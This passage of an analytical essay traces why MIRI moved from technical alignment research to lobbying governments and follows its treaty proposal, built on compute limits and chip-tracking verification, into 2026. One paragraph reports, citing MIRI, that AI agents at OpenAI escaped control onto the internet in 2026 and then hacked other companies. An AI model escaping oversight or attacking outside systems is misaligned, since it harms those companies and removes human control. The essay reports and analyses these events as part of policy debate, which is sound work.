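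There was some evidence for this last reason. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Harlan Stewart wrote in MIRI's newsletter that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House briefing. The deep-learning pioneers Hinton and Bengio had begun to warn publicly about AI, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In December Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a Senate forum on the subject, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

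Even so, MIRI had not become optimistic about governments. It said policy work seemed very unlikely to save the world, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. If someone's estimate of the chance that technical work will succeed falls from 10% to 1%, while their estimate for a treaty rises from 1% to 2%, they will now think the treaty is the better plan, even though they give it a 98% chance of failing.

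Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the overall choice. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but thought it was better suited to research in the longer run, including research that regulators could use, such as work on safety standards. She expected technical arguments aimed at government scientists and laboratory leaders to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years. A reader who commented on the announcement thought MIRI was giving up on alignment too early. The reader estimated that only about ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to the problem, many of them sharing the same basic assumptions, and compared the situation to physicists' decades-long search for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

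Another reader worried about relying so heavily on the claim that alignment is hard. A MIRI employee replied that they were comfortable assuming nobody would solve alignment in time, but that without this assumption they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention." If AI were easy to direct at concrete tasks, they would rather use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world. So for at least some of the staff, the case for government intervention depended on the failure of the technical plan.

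### The reversal as a test of the explanations

MIRI's change of strategy best fits the explanation that beliefs about tractability determined who turned to governance. MIRI kept to technical research through AlphaGo's victories and Open Philanthropy's grants, and changed course when it judged that persuading governments had become more likely to work than mathematical research. Its leaders' belief in the danger from AI had hardly changed in twenty years.

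The dates also show that despair about technical work was not enough by itself to turn MIRI to policy, or it would have done so in 2021. Soares was still arguing against hope in governments in October 2022, and MIRI changed direction only after officials and the public had reacted to ChatGPT. Hiring and other practical matters may explain some of the two-year delay, but Soares's post is good evidence that the delay was not only administrative.

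The prospect of new funding explains little of MIRI's change. At the end of 2024, MIRI didn't know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would support its policy work. It had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, so it could afford to change course before finding new donors.

Public milestones mattered in 2023 mostly because they changed how other people reacted. Officials had been interested in AI after AlphaGo mainly for its effects on jobs, growth and military power, but after ChatGPT some of them asked about extinction. Endorsements from famous researchers also helped, and they were much more specific than the 2015 open letter. The expectation that large laboratories would build advanced AI is less visible in MIRI's reasons, although a halt to large training runs makes sense only if dangerous AI needs them.

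MIRI took a different route from the one others had taken in the 2010s. FHI opened its governance programme and Open Philanthropy made its first governance grants without giving up on technical research, which both still supported. They apparently thought only that governance was promising enough to deserve a share of the effort. MIRI's case therefore suggests why it held out for so long, but is weaker evidence about what first persuaded the others. It is also a single case in which several things changed within a few months, and MIRI explained them itself afterwards.

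### MIRI and governments in 2026

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft of the kind of agreement it had once thought out of reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed to stop the advance of dangerous capabilities while preserving access to current, safe uses of AI. In posts that month, the MIRI Technical Governance Team explained how it had chosen limits on training compute and answered the objection that countries would cheat with secret projects. Introducing another paper, MIRI noted that knowing where AI chips are and how people use them helps to verify an agreement. The plan therefore depends on dangerous AI needing a great deal of hardware. Better software could still let a secret project succeed with fewer chips, as Yudkowsky had long worried.

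By June 2026 the team had written six more papers for an international conference (MIRI, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, 2026). MIRI's leaders had also become much better known. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller in September 2025, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026 (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026).

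They also described something like the warning shots Soares had discussed in 2022. In May 2026 AI agents at OpenAI got out of control and onto the internet, and in July they began to hack other companies. Soon afterwards, according to MIRI, the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown. In the 2022 discussion, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had said he mainly hoped a warning shot would change how AI companies behaved, rather than lead to new laws. The calls fit his hope better than they fit Soares's title, though they were only calls for a possible slowdown.

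World leaders also called for limits on the race to superintelligence at the United Nations in September. In *Statement*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building but said the situation was urgent and needed practical solutions. The claim that officials would never take the danger seriously now looks wrong. It is still unknown whether they have done so in time, and the start of Dai's scramble would probably have looked much like this.

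There is less sign that governments will avoid a race. In September, the American research organisation RAND published a strategy for securing the United States' "geopolitical advantage" on the way to superintelligence. RAND also recommended building the technology to verify possible agreements, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*. Keeping both options open is sensible for one country, but another country could see it as preparation for a race. In a memo it updated in October, MIRI collected Chinese statements as evidence that China had been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. But China's national plan that same year called for a first-mover advantage in AI.

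An enforceable agreement still looks distant. The AI company employees who spoke out in 2026 asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI. An agreement like MIRI's would need such tools from the start. Governments would also have to do much more to carry out MIRI's proposed halt than to support this work, and the halt could hardly succeed without both the United States and China.
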